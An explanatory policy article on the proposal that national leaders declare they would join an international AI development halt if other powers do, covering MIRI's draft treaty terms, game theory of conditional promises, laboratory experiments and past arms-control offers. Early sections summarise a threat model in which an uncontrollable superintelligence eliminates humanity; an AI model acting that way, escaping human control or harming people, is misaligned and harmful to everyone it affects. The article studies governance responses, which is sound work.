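# Asking national leaders to declare they would join an AI halt treaty if others do

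## What Yudkowsky and Soares ask officials to say

A conditional declaration on artificial intelligence is a public statement by an official that their country would join an international halt on AI development if other major powers joined too. The halt would have no fixed end date and would cover AI training and research that advance towards superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would mainly affect frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The declaration is not binding and does not itself stop any AI development, but its advocates want officials to make it because they hope that enough such statements would make a treaty possible.

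The request comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. Yudkowsky treats this as close to certain. In The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, he compares asking whether recent research has changed his mind to asking a physicist whether rocks still fall off cliffs.

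*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four of Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues at MIRI, gives a short version of the case. An AI's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights, which are set by an automated training process rather than written line by line by engineers. Nobody can read those weights well enough to say why the system made a choice or how it would act in unfamiliar conditions, or adjust them by hand to install a chosen goal. A system much more capable than its makers might get rid of humans to stop them building competitors to it, or kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is more than governments should accept, so their policy does not depend on the book's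 near-certainty. An official could make the declaration on that weaker ground.

### The wording

The book's website offers readers a template letter to their elected representatives. In *my letter to my representatives on super ai*, April (2025) posted a letter to a House member and two senators that kept the template's request unchanged. The letter urges each of them to say publicly that they "would support an international agreement banning the development of superintelligence" worldwide. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares ask political leaders more broadly to "declare support for such a treaty" and to start writing it at once.

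Both sentences imply the condition "if others join" without stating it, because an international agreement exists only once several states accept it. An official who backs one has therefore promised nothing about what their country will do alone. The template also doesn't specify which countries must join, so a senator could repeat its sentence and have in mind a pact with Beijing or one among all members of the United Nations. A head of government who said "we will stop if China stops" would tell a foreign government far more. Such a statement is a fair reading of what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it is stronger than the template.

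The meaning of the statement also depends on the speaker's office. A president can open negotiations, and a senator can vote on a treaty once one exists. House members don't vote on treaties, so the same statement from one of them is closer to an endorsement than an offer.

*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* suggests why officials are asked for public statements and not just private agreement. Soares writes there that various officials in Washington already share his concerns but lack the power to act unless far more officials, in the United States and abroad, get involved. He has also watched people who worry about superintelligence talk instead about deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism because those subjects seem safer. He thinks listeners notice the evasion, and that remedies for deepfakes do little about superintelligence. At one dinner, he recalls, guests raised AI-assisted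 terrorism, and a sitting elected official replied that he had a more urgent fear of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might arrive within three years. Soares is an interested party and the story concerns one unnamed politician, but if it is at all typical, some officials already privately believe what the letter asks them to say publicly.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar request of their readers. On the If Anyone Builds It site, people can pledge to march in Washington for a treaty if 100,000 people make the same pledge. The stated reason for the threshold is that a small march can send the wrong message. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, the page's designer names the pledge after the crowdfunding site, where backers pay only if a project reaches its target. An undated copy of the march page shows 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the threshold. The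 march pledge is much more specific than the request to officials because it has a defined act, a number and a public counter. A legislator who follows the template has no similar way to know when the condition has been met.

### Not a pause, a treaty or a tripwire

A country whose leader makes a conditional declaration goes on training AI until the others agree. Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for a unilateral halt, which they think would fail because development would continue in other countries until someone built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Under a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

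The six-month figure is an estimate from 2025 and will change as the gap between American and Chinese models changes. It also seems to depend on the follower keeping up its pace with no leader to follow, and it is hard to know whether that would happen. It measures only the time to reach the existing frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far the frontier is from superintelligence. Still, even if the true figure were a year or more, a lone pause would use up the American lead without removing the danger they describe, which is why the declaration is conditional on others joining.

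Jon Bateman, interviewing Soares for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2025, described the goal as a "binding freeze on most advanced AI research". A declaration, unlike a signed treaty, is not binding. It needs no ratification or inspectors, and an official can make it before any treaty text exists. The official can also retract it the next day, whereas a state leaving the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would have to give twelve months' notice and either remove its large AI chip clusters from its territory or permanently disable them.

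People also confuse the declaration, which is conditional on what other governments do, with an "if-then" commitment, which is triggered by what an AI system can do. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed an if-then commitment in 2024 called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. States would sign it in advance and stop unsafe training once AI came close to escaping human control. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* gives a diagnosis similar to MIRI's. It says that work on alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, has moved much more slowly than AI itself, and that one friendly AI would not necessarily stop unfriendly ones.

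A capability trigger appeals to a leader who doubts the danger, because signing requires little until the evidence arrives. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a government that waits for evidence may get it only after the dangerous system exists. A capability trigger also requires someone to judge whether an AI has crossed the line, and companies and governments will dispute the tests. It is much easier to establish whether China has signed a treaty. A leader could attach both conditions to one statement, though each added condition gives the leader another way out.

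### What the speaker would be agreeing to join

After members of Congress asked Yudkowsky and Soares for concrete proposals, MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares present the text as a starting point, warn that they are not policy experts, and say they do not expect governments to pass it tomorrow. The full text is on the same site, in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues, from the same team, is a fuller version. An official who makes the declaration endorses neither document, but they are the best guide to what the people asking for it have in mind.

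Both drafts set the same limits on training, and both count it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, states would ban new training runs. They would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would report a run before starting it, and an international body could monitor it.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, no approval would be necessary.

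States would also register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and move those clusters into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. At full rated speed, which real training does not reach, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone hiding a cluster just under the size limit therefore could not train a large new model in any useful time. The same cluster could reach the 10^23 limit on further training of existing models in about ten weeks, so the margin there is thinner.

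These terms go slightly further than a halt. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed ceiling, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were already above it. People could keep using those models, but developers would have to train any new model with less computing power than those had taken.

A cap on computing power would not be enough by itself, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10^24 limit could achieve what required 3 × 10^24 a year earlier. Both drafts therefore restrict research as well as training, including work on better training algorithms, more efficient AI chips, and methods for spreading training across consumer hardware. The website's draft would require each state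 to penalise researchers who broke the rules. Many politicians may find restricting research harder to defend than capping data centres, and Scher and colleagues themselves call it controversial and "normally a bad idea", though necessary in this case.

To enforce the treaty, members could take what the drafts call protective actions if credible evidence showed that anyone, including a state outside the treaty, was trying to build a superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The last resort would be force, meaning sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, signatories need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but they must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others. In the November text they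 also agree not to treat a measured strike under these rules as provocation. If these are the terms, a prime minister who says "we would join" is saying that their country would stand aside while another member bombed a data centre.

The two drafts differ on who governs. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It site creates an International Superintelligence Agency under a 15-seat executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold seats automatically, and the treaty's members elect the other ten by region. Most decisions need only a majority, so the United States could be outvoted on whether inspectors enter an American site. The Scher and colleagues draft starts with a council of two members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and either country can veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. Any training run in the monitored band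 also requires inspectors from both countries to be present and to approve it in writing. Under the website's draft, 30 days of silence from the agency would count as approval, unless it asked for more time.

Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council because they think participation by the United States and China matters most, and because fewer members can change the rules faster. They expect nearly all other states to follow. For an American official under the November plan, "if others join" therefore mostly means "if China joins". A French president might gladly offer to join a body in which France has a permanent seat but hesitate to join one run by two other countries. Two leaders could make the same declaration in good faith and then disagree about who should run the body once negotiations began.

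An appendix to the November report lists measures that governments could begin at once, but a conditional declaration is not among them. The measures include tracking AI chips, funding research on how each party could verify that the others are keeping an agreement, and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. The closest item is a general call to support preparations for an agreement and avoid steps that would make one harder, such as building covert data centres. The omission may mean little, since Scher and colleagues say the list is not comprehensive. But they think the political will for a halt is missing, and most of the measures they list are technical and administrative work that would not create it.

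The next appendix does open with a joint statement by heads of state. It traces one path from the present to the full agreement, which Scher and colleagues label a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders declare their support for responsible AI, rule out certain uses, and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, but they do not mention stopping. Negotiations on a training ban begin only in the third stage, after both countries have begun exchanging confidential information about their most consequential AI systems. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft advise against taking smaller steps first to keep a halt available for later, on the ground that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

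## Theory and experiments on conditional promises

Whether a conditional declaration can change another country's behaviour depends on why the two countries are racing. Game theory distinguishes two cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a race. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and otherwise prefers to race. A promise can therefore influence behaviour much more in an assurance game, by leading the other side to expect restraint.

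### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose either to halt or to race towards superintelligence. If both halt, each gets 0. If either races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p, and each state gets −100. If there is no catastrophe, a state that raced alone gets 20 and the state that halted gets −20, but if both raced, each gets 0 on average because either may win. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table gives a state's average result for three values of p.

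| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the other halts | 8 | −16 | −52 |
| It halts, the other races | −28 | −44 | −68 |
| Both race | −10 | −30 | −60 |

At p = 0.1, racing is better whatever the other state does (8 against 0 if the other halts, −10 against −28 if it races), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.3, a state still does better to race if the other races, but it does better to halt if the other halts, which makes this an assurance game. The game changes at p = 1/6, where a lone racer's average result, 20 − 120p, falls to zero. Larger prizes would raise this threshold. If the winner got 50 and the loser −50, it would be 1/3.

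Above the line, a state's best choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to the other state halting. Halting is better than racing by 120p − 20 if the other state halts, and worse by 20 − 20p if it races. Halting therefore has the higher expected payoff when q exceeds (1 − p)/(5p), which is about 47% at p = 0.3 and 13% at p = 0.6.

A declaration can help by raising each side's estimate of the chance that the other will halt. Two governments that both put p at 0.3 and give each other a 35% chance of halting will both race, although both would rather stop. If exchanging declarations raises that estimate to 50%, halting becomes the better choice for each. At p = 0.1, no increase is enough, because racing is better even against a state that is certain to halt.

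The condition also protects a state from halting alone. At p = 0.3, a state that halts unconditionally risks a payoff of −44, compared with −30 if both it and its rival race. A state that says "we will if you will" keeps racing until the other joins, so it is no worse off if its offer goes unanswered.

If each state's halt could start and end only when the other's did, the only options would be both halting or both racing. Both halting would be the better option at any p above zero, even in the prisoner's dilemma. A speech can't tie the two halts together, so at p = 0.1, a state that had talked its rival into halting would gain 8 by continuing to race.

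The example also treats one racer as just as dangerous as two. If a lone racer would be more careful, with p at 0.3 for one racer and 0.6 for two, then halting alone (−44) would be better than joining the race (−60), and a state could halt without waiting for others. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a lone racer to be less dangerous, since they think whoever is left will build the same thing.

### What leaders would have to believe

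In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a country that understood the danger would have "no incentive" to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty. Their argument assumes that p is high. At p = 0.95, a state in the example should halt if it sees even a 1% chance that the other will. At p = 1, a state whose rival races is destroyed whether or not it races too, so it gains nothing by racing.

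Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state that saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. In the example, a lone racer averages 14 at p = 0.05, so a state would not have to be reckless to race. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a state has misread the evidence. Perhaps it has, but a leader can study the same evidence and still estimate the risk at 5%, and a declaration from that leader would be worth little.

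Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with North Korea is less reassuring than they suggest. They point out that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders know nobody would win. But North Korea did build the weapons, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that merely building superintelligence would be fatal. A government that expects to control a superintelligence may not see building one as comparable to using nuclear weapons.

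Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without claiming that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They take the two assumptions behind the usual case for an American race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. From these they derive three dangers:

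- A nuclear-armed rival that saw its deterrent about to fail might attack the project before it was finished.
- A decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden leap in capability, which is when developers are most likely to lose control.
- The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so that an American victory might end American democracy.

All three raise the chance that a race ends in disaster for the racer, and so raise p. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

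Much of their result depends on what they assume states want. If a state cares only about survival, winning is worth no more than not losing, so the lone racer's payoff in the example falls from 20 to 0. The example then becomes an assurance game at every p above zero, though a low p means a state needs more confidence that the other will halt. At p = 0.1, it would need to be 64% sure. The argument is therefore weaker for any government that wants dominance for its own sake. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

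Countries may prefer joint restraint and still not achieve it. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad and wants to survive, it will build. It would hold back only if a declaration from Beijing convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%.

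### Would anyone believe it?

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that bind no one and carry no penalty. A leader's declaration isn't quite cheap talk, since a leader who breaks a public promise loses credibility. Katzke and Futerman still class such a declaration as a relatively weak commitment device, and they doubt that any realistic commitment can change a state's incentives when it thinks its survival is at stake.

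The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the standard objection in 1990. Two hunters can each hunt stag, which takes both of them, or rabbits, which one can catch alone. Both do best if both hunt stag. But in Aumann's version, a hunter who has decided to hunt rabbits also does better if the other hunts stag, because there is less competition for the rabbits. Either way, a hunter wants the other to hunt stag, and so will promise to hunt stag too. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement to do so therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do".

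The worked example has the same feature. At p = 0.3, a state that means to race averages −16 if its rival halts and −30 if its rival races, so it has an incentive to promise to halt. The deceiver's gain is 20(1 − p), which is 19 at p = 0.05 and 8 at p = 0.6, so the temptation to make a false promise is greatest for the governments that fear the technology least.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) apply two tests to a promise. A promise is self-committing if the speaker has reason to keep it once it is believed, and self-signalling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests, and they expect it to achieve nothing. In a stag hunt, it passes the first and fails the second. They accept that Aumann's argument has force there but suspect that talk will still "do a good deal" to bring the hunters together.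 They add that competition law forbids rival firms to discuss prices. Legislators evidently expect such talk to work, even though an invitation to collude has the same weakness as the hunter's promise.

A declaration might work partly because lying also hurts the liar. At p = 0.3, a state that fools its rival into halting and then races gets −16, whereas keeping its word would have given it 0. A speaker who expects to be believed therefore has a motive to be honest, and a listener who sees this has some reason to believe the speaker. Both this reasoning and the sceptic's are circular, so logic alone does not determine which one real people will follow.

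In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling offer a psychological explanation. In their model, players doubt how far others have thought the game through, and a message reassures them. The model predicts that messages improve results in stag hunts but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What happened in the laboratory

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had subjects play a stag hunt for points. The risky choice earned each player 1,000 points if both made it, but a player who made it alone got nothing. The safe choice earned 800 points whatever the other player did. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pairs reached the 1,000-point outcome when players couldn't send messages, 53% did when one player could announce an intention, and about 90% did when both could.

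Those results suggest that talk helps, but Charness points out that they don't refute Aumann's argument, because a player who took the safe 800 gained nothing by misleading the other. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared games with and without a reason to mislead, using 160 subjects in Manchester. The first game had the same payoffs as before, and messages from both players raised the frequency of the better outcome from 2% to 70%. In the second game, a player who chose safely got 900 if the other took the risk and 700 if not, which gave each a reason to mislead the other. Messages then raised the frequency of the better outcome only from 5.5% to 18.5%. When both players had promised to take the risk, both did so 93% of the time in the first game and 25% in the second.

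Charness got nearly the opposite result in Barcelona. His 252 subjects, mostly undergraduates, played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In the main treatment, one member of each pair marked a slip of paper reading "I intend to play" A or B before both chose. The payoffs gave the sender the reason to lie that Aumann had described. Pairs reached the better outcome 86% of the time with the message and 16% without it. The risky choice was worthwhile only if a player was sufficiently sure the other would also make it, with a threshold between two-thirds and seven-eighths. In the worked example, thresholds that high occur only when p is around 0.2, so these subjects needed more confidence in each other than two governments that both put p at 0.3 or more would need.

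It isn't clear why the two experiments got different results. Charness ran the second Manchester game with a message from only one player, and 84% of pairs reached the better outcome, so the payoffs alone can't explain the gap. Two messages sent at once may be harder to interpret than one clear statement, written slips may be more persuasive than a computer screen, or the students in the two cities may have expected different things of each other. Results from other stag hunts also conflict. Ellingsen and Östling cite one in which 52% of pairs succeeded with one speaker and 34% with two, the reverse of what Cooper and colleagues found. Since a halt needs promises from at least two governments, the low Manchester figure deserves more weight than this literature seems to give it. But governments can speak in turn and answer each other, which the Manchester students could not do.

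Charness also tested whether the order of choice and message mattered. When senders had to fix their choice before writing the message, and receivers knew this, the rate of the better outcome fell to 38%. Results varied widely among the six groups, with two cooperating almost throughout and two almost never. On his most cautious statistical test, the results did not differ significantly from those with no message. A government that has already funded an AI race and then says it would be glad to stop is in a similar position to these senders, because its listeners may reasonably suspect that it made its decision before it spoke.

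In his prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, and about one in ten of them kept the promise. Receivers did not trust these promises, and both players cooperated in 2% of cases. If p is below 1/6, this is the more relevant result.

None of this carries over directly to governments. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that experimenters pair strangers anonymously, tell everyone the payoffs and remove as much other uncertainty as they can, so that they know exactly which game the subjects are playing. The American and Chinese governments have decades of history with each other, and they may not agree on p. A student's choice takes effect immediately and in full, but a state can halt some projects, hide others, and change its leader before the halt is finished.

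The stakes differ too. Charness's subjects earned about $10, and those who trusted the wrong partner lost less than 50 cents and tried again in the next round. Some may have told the truth simply because they dislike lying, but national leaders might lie anyway if they thought their country's survival depended on it. Reputation could encourage honesty, as Charness notes, because states deal with each other repeatedly and remember past conduct.

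Some laboratory evidence supports asking many leaders to speak publicly. In a 2007 review, Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber concluded that talk can bring large groups to the best outcome in group versions of the stag hunt, where the least cooperative member sets everyone's result. But they add, in a passage that Ellingsen and Östling quote, that every player must send a message and all must know what the others sent.

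### When talk is not enough

Verification matters most when governments think the danger is small, because a declaration alone would not hold them to a halt. If inspectors in the worked example catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other state to resume racing on equal terms, a state gains nothing by cheating once d reaches (1 − 6p)/(1 − p). The inspectors need to catch 44% of cheats at p = 0.1 and 74% at p = 0.05. Inspection of that quality could sustain a halt even between such governments. Above p = 1/6, neither state gains by cheating on a partner that halts, so inspection mainly serves to assure each that the other has halted. Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

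Laboratory experiments provide surprisingly little evidence that seeing a partner's actions increases cooperation more than receiving a message from them. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) let some subjects receive a message and others see what their partner had done in the previous round, against someone else. They predicted that observation would work better in the prisoner's dilemma, but both raised cooperation from 22% to about 40%. This is only weak evidence against verification, because seeing what someone did in the past is a poor substitute for inspecting a data centre today. The result does suggest that people keep promises in a prisoner's dilemma somewhat more often than the theory, or the behaviour of Charness's subjects, would lead one to expect.

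The problem is harder when the governments disagree about p. Suppose one puts it at 0.6 and its rival puts it at 0.05. The more worried government would halt if it saw a 13% chance that its rival would halt too, but it knows that its rival prefers to race whatever happens, so it may think the chance is lower than that. Declaring that it would join a halt doesn't change the rival's preference, because the rival would be happy to let it halt alone. Persuasion could help by raising the rival's estimate of p. Otherwise, somebody has to change the rival's payoffs. In this example, any penalty above 14 for racing alone would make halting the rival's best response to a halt.

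Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they say that an alliance of worried powers could change the incentives of a leader who doubts the danger by making clear that it would treat an attempt at superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes combining rewards, such as access to the members' supervised computing clusters, with sanctions and bans on importing outsiders' AI services. It also warns that members who are not certain they can stop an outside project may abandon the halt and join the race. Katzke and Futerman assume that every state understands the danger, so they think rational states would have no reason to cheat and enforcement would rarely be necessary. MIRI is planning for some states that do not understand it.

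Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often exposes other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be smaller for superintelligence, since a project would need enormous data centres that are visible from outside and can be separated from ordinary civilian AI. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to train across scattered sites or with far fewer chips.

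An offer to accept inspectors would also partly answer Aumann's objection. A state that plans to cheat wants its rival to halt just as much as an honest state does, but it has much more to fear from inspectors. This makes "we will stop if you stop, and you may come and check" harder to say in bad faith than "we will stop if you stop". However, an honest government with secrets to protect might also hesitate to make the offer, and the offer is only talk until the government lets the inspectors in.

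## Past offers of the form "we will if you will"

Governments have often offered to hold back if their rivals did the same, and the results have ranged from a treaty within three months to nothing. Of four well-known offers, one concerned battleships, two concerned nuclear tests and one concerned greenhouse gases. Unlike the students in Barcelona and Manchester, these governments knew each other well, could spy on each other and had legislatures to satisfy.

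### Battleships, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building new battleships, partly in answer to one another. President Warren Harding invited them to a conference in Washington, along with France and Italy. On 12 November 1921 his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened it with a detailed plan. If the others accepted, the United States would scrap 15 older battleships and 15 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) that it was then building, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Hughes then named the British and Japanese ships that would have to go. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped across the three navies, which would leave Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. None of the three would start building another capital ship for ten years.

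Hughes said that no naval power "should be expected to make these sacrifices alone", according to Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). He explained that he was naming specific ships because the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had passed resolutions calling limits on arms desirable, and the arms race had continued anyway until it ended in war. The template letter to Congress asks officials to "support an international agreement", which is much closer to the Hague resolutions than to Hughes's list of ships.

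Under the American plan, each country would tell the others when it laid a keel, finished a ship or scrapped one. There would be no inspectors. Reporting was probably enough, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

Hughes's offer led to 90 days of bargaining, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute. Britain and Japan each kept a prized new ship that Hughes had wanted scrapped or hoped to do without. Japan accepted a fleet 60% as large as the American one, and in return the others agreed not to strengthen their island bases in the western Pacific. The five powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922, and over the next five years they scrapped ships "precisely as the treaty directed". But navies then competed in building cruisers, because the treaty did not limit their number. In January 1936 Japan walked out of talks on renewing the limits.

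It is unclear how much of this the offer caused. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that arms control usually ratifies what governments have already decided, and he has good evidence here. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had already concluded that his country could not afford the fleet it had planned and wanted an excuse to drop it. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* adds that Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921 and that Japan's navy was taking almost a third of the national budget. Congress was also pressing Harding to cut naval spending. In the terms of the worked example, all three governments already preferred joint restraint to a race.

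They still had to agree on terms, which could have been much weaker. The US Navy's advisory board had proposed letting the American and British battle fleets grow to a million tons each, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. The treaty limited them to 525,000 tons each and Japan's to 315,000, as EBSCO's *Washington Naval Conference* records. Hughes's offer therefore seems to have contributed more to the depth and speed of the cuts than to the willingness to make them.

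The offer was not entirely sincere, either. Harding wanted to keep his six new battle cruisers, all of which were on Hughes's list. The National Interest quotes Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, as expecting Britain and Japan to refuse and take the blame. Harding said privately that if they refused, the United States would race, and both countries knew it could outbuild them. But they accepted, and the United States had to scrap the ships. So a leader who makes a precise public offer may have to keep it, even if he made it for the wrong reasons.

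### Nuclear tests, 1958–63

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did, as the research organisation CNA recounts in *Working with the Adversary* (2023). President Dwight Eisenhower objected in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), pointing out that the Soviet Union had just finished an exceptionally intense series of tests, while an American series was about to begin. Accepting the offer would therefore have stopped testing at a time that favoured the Soviet Union.

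That summer, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that policing a test ban was technically possible. Eisenhower responded on 22 August with his own offer, in the *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). If the other nuclear powers agreed to negotiate, the United States would stop testing for one year from the start of talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". It could then extend the pause a year at a time if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress.

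Because the date was set in advance, both sides hurried through tests before the talks opened on 31 October. The United States and Britain then stopped, but the Soviet Union continued testing for several more days. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its promise, but it would keep to the pause "for the time being". The Soviet tests then ceased. If he had applied his condition strictly, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

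The pause lasted until September 1961 without an inspection system. The two sides could detect large explosions from a distance but disagreed over how well instruments could detect small underground ones. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says the Soviet Union also feared that inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated the size of its nuclear arsenal, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Eisenhower's formal pledge expired at the end of 1959, when the two sides were not close to an agreement. For the last 20 months, the pause depended on little more than each side's expectation that the other would continue it.

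The Soviet Union ended the pause with an atmospheric test on 1 September 1961, and the United States tested underground two weeks later, according to EBSCO. The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure for new tests on both sides, including from Americans who wanted to try out small battlefield weapons. The failure damaged trust in such promises. When talks reopened that November, Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to promise another pause before there was a treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

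Less than two years later, President John F. Kennedy made such a promise anyway. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He added that this declaration was "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but that he hoped it would help bring one about. Negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty 45 days later. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them without inspectors, but allowed them underground.

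Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments would soon hold talks in Moscow, so the speed alone does not show that the speech was decisive. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told an American envoy that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, which suggests that it improved the mood. But he was praising the whole speech, much of which was about peace between the two countries, and not necessarily the pledge.

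A better reason to doubt that the pledge was decisive is that much the same terms had failed two years earlier. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning atmospheric tests without requiring inspections, and Moscow rejected the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Soviet Union had just started a new series of tests. By 1963 it had completed that series, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both the American and Soviet governments. These circumstances probably mattered more than the wording of any offer.

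### The test ban that needs 44 ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban underground tests as well. It takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 listed states ratifies it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The listed states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Each state that ratifies is in effect agreeing to be bound if all the listed states ratify.

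By September 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it (Bjertén 2025, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*), and Tonga has ratified it since. But the treaty still lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states it needs to enter into force: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States (Nuclear Energy Agency, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*). It was still not in force on its thirtieth anniversary in September 2026.

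Some of the nine are waiting for each other. Pakistan said in 1996 that it would not sign unless India did. India objected to the treaty itself, which set no timetable for the nuclear powers to disarm, so Pakistan's condition was unlikely to be met. Both countries tested weapons in 1998, and neither has signed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says other states have tied their ratification to that of the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify.

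This kind of waiting depends on how each government words its condition. Two governments that each say "we will sign when you sign" can sign together, but if each says "we will sign once you have signed", neither can go first. The treaty's rule ought to prevent this, because a state that ratifies early does not take on the full ban until the other listed states have ratified too. Some states still wait, which suggests that they want to keep their ratification as a bargaining chip, or that they don't much want the treaty and find the condition a convenient excuse. Outsiders can't easily tell which.

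A condition is also less likely to be met the more states it names. If each of the 44 had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would ratify is about 10%. With two states it would be about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real decisions are not independent and one ratification can encourage another. A prime minister who promises to join an AI halt "if all major powers do" gives each of those powers a veto. A promise to join once the United States and China have joined limits the veto to those two, but it risks leaving some other capable country outside.

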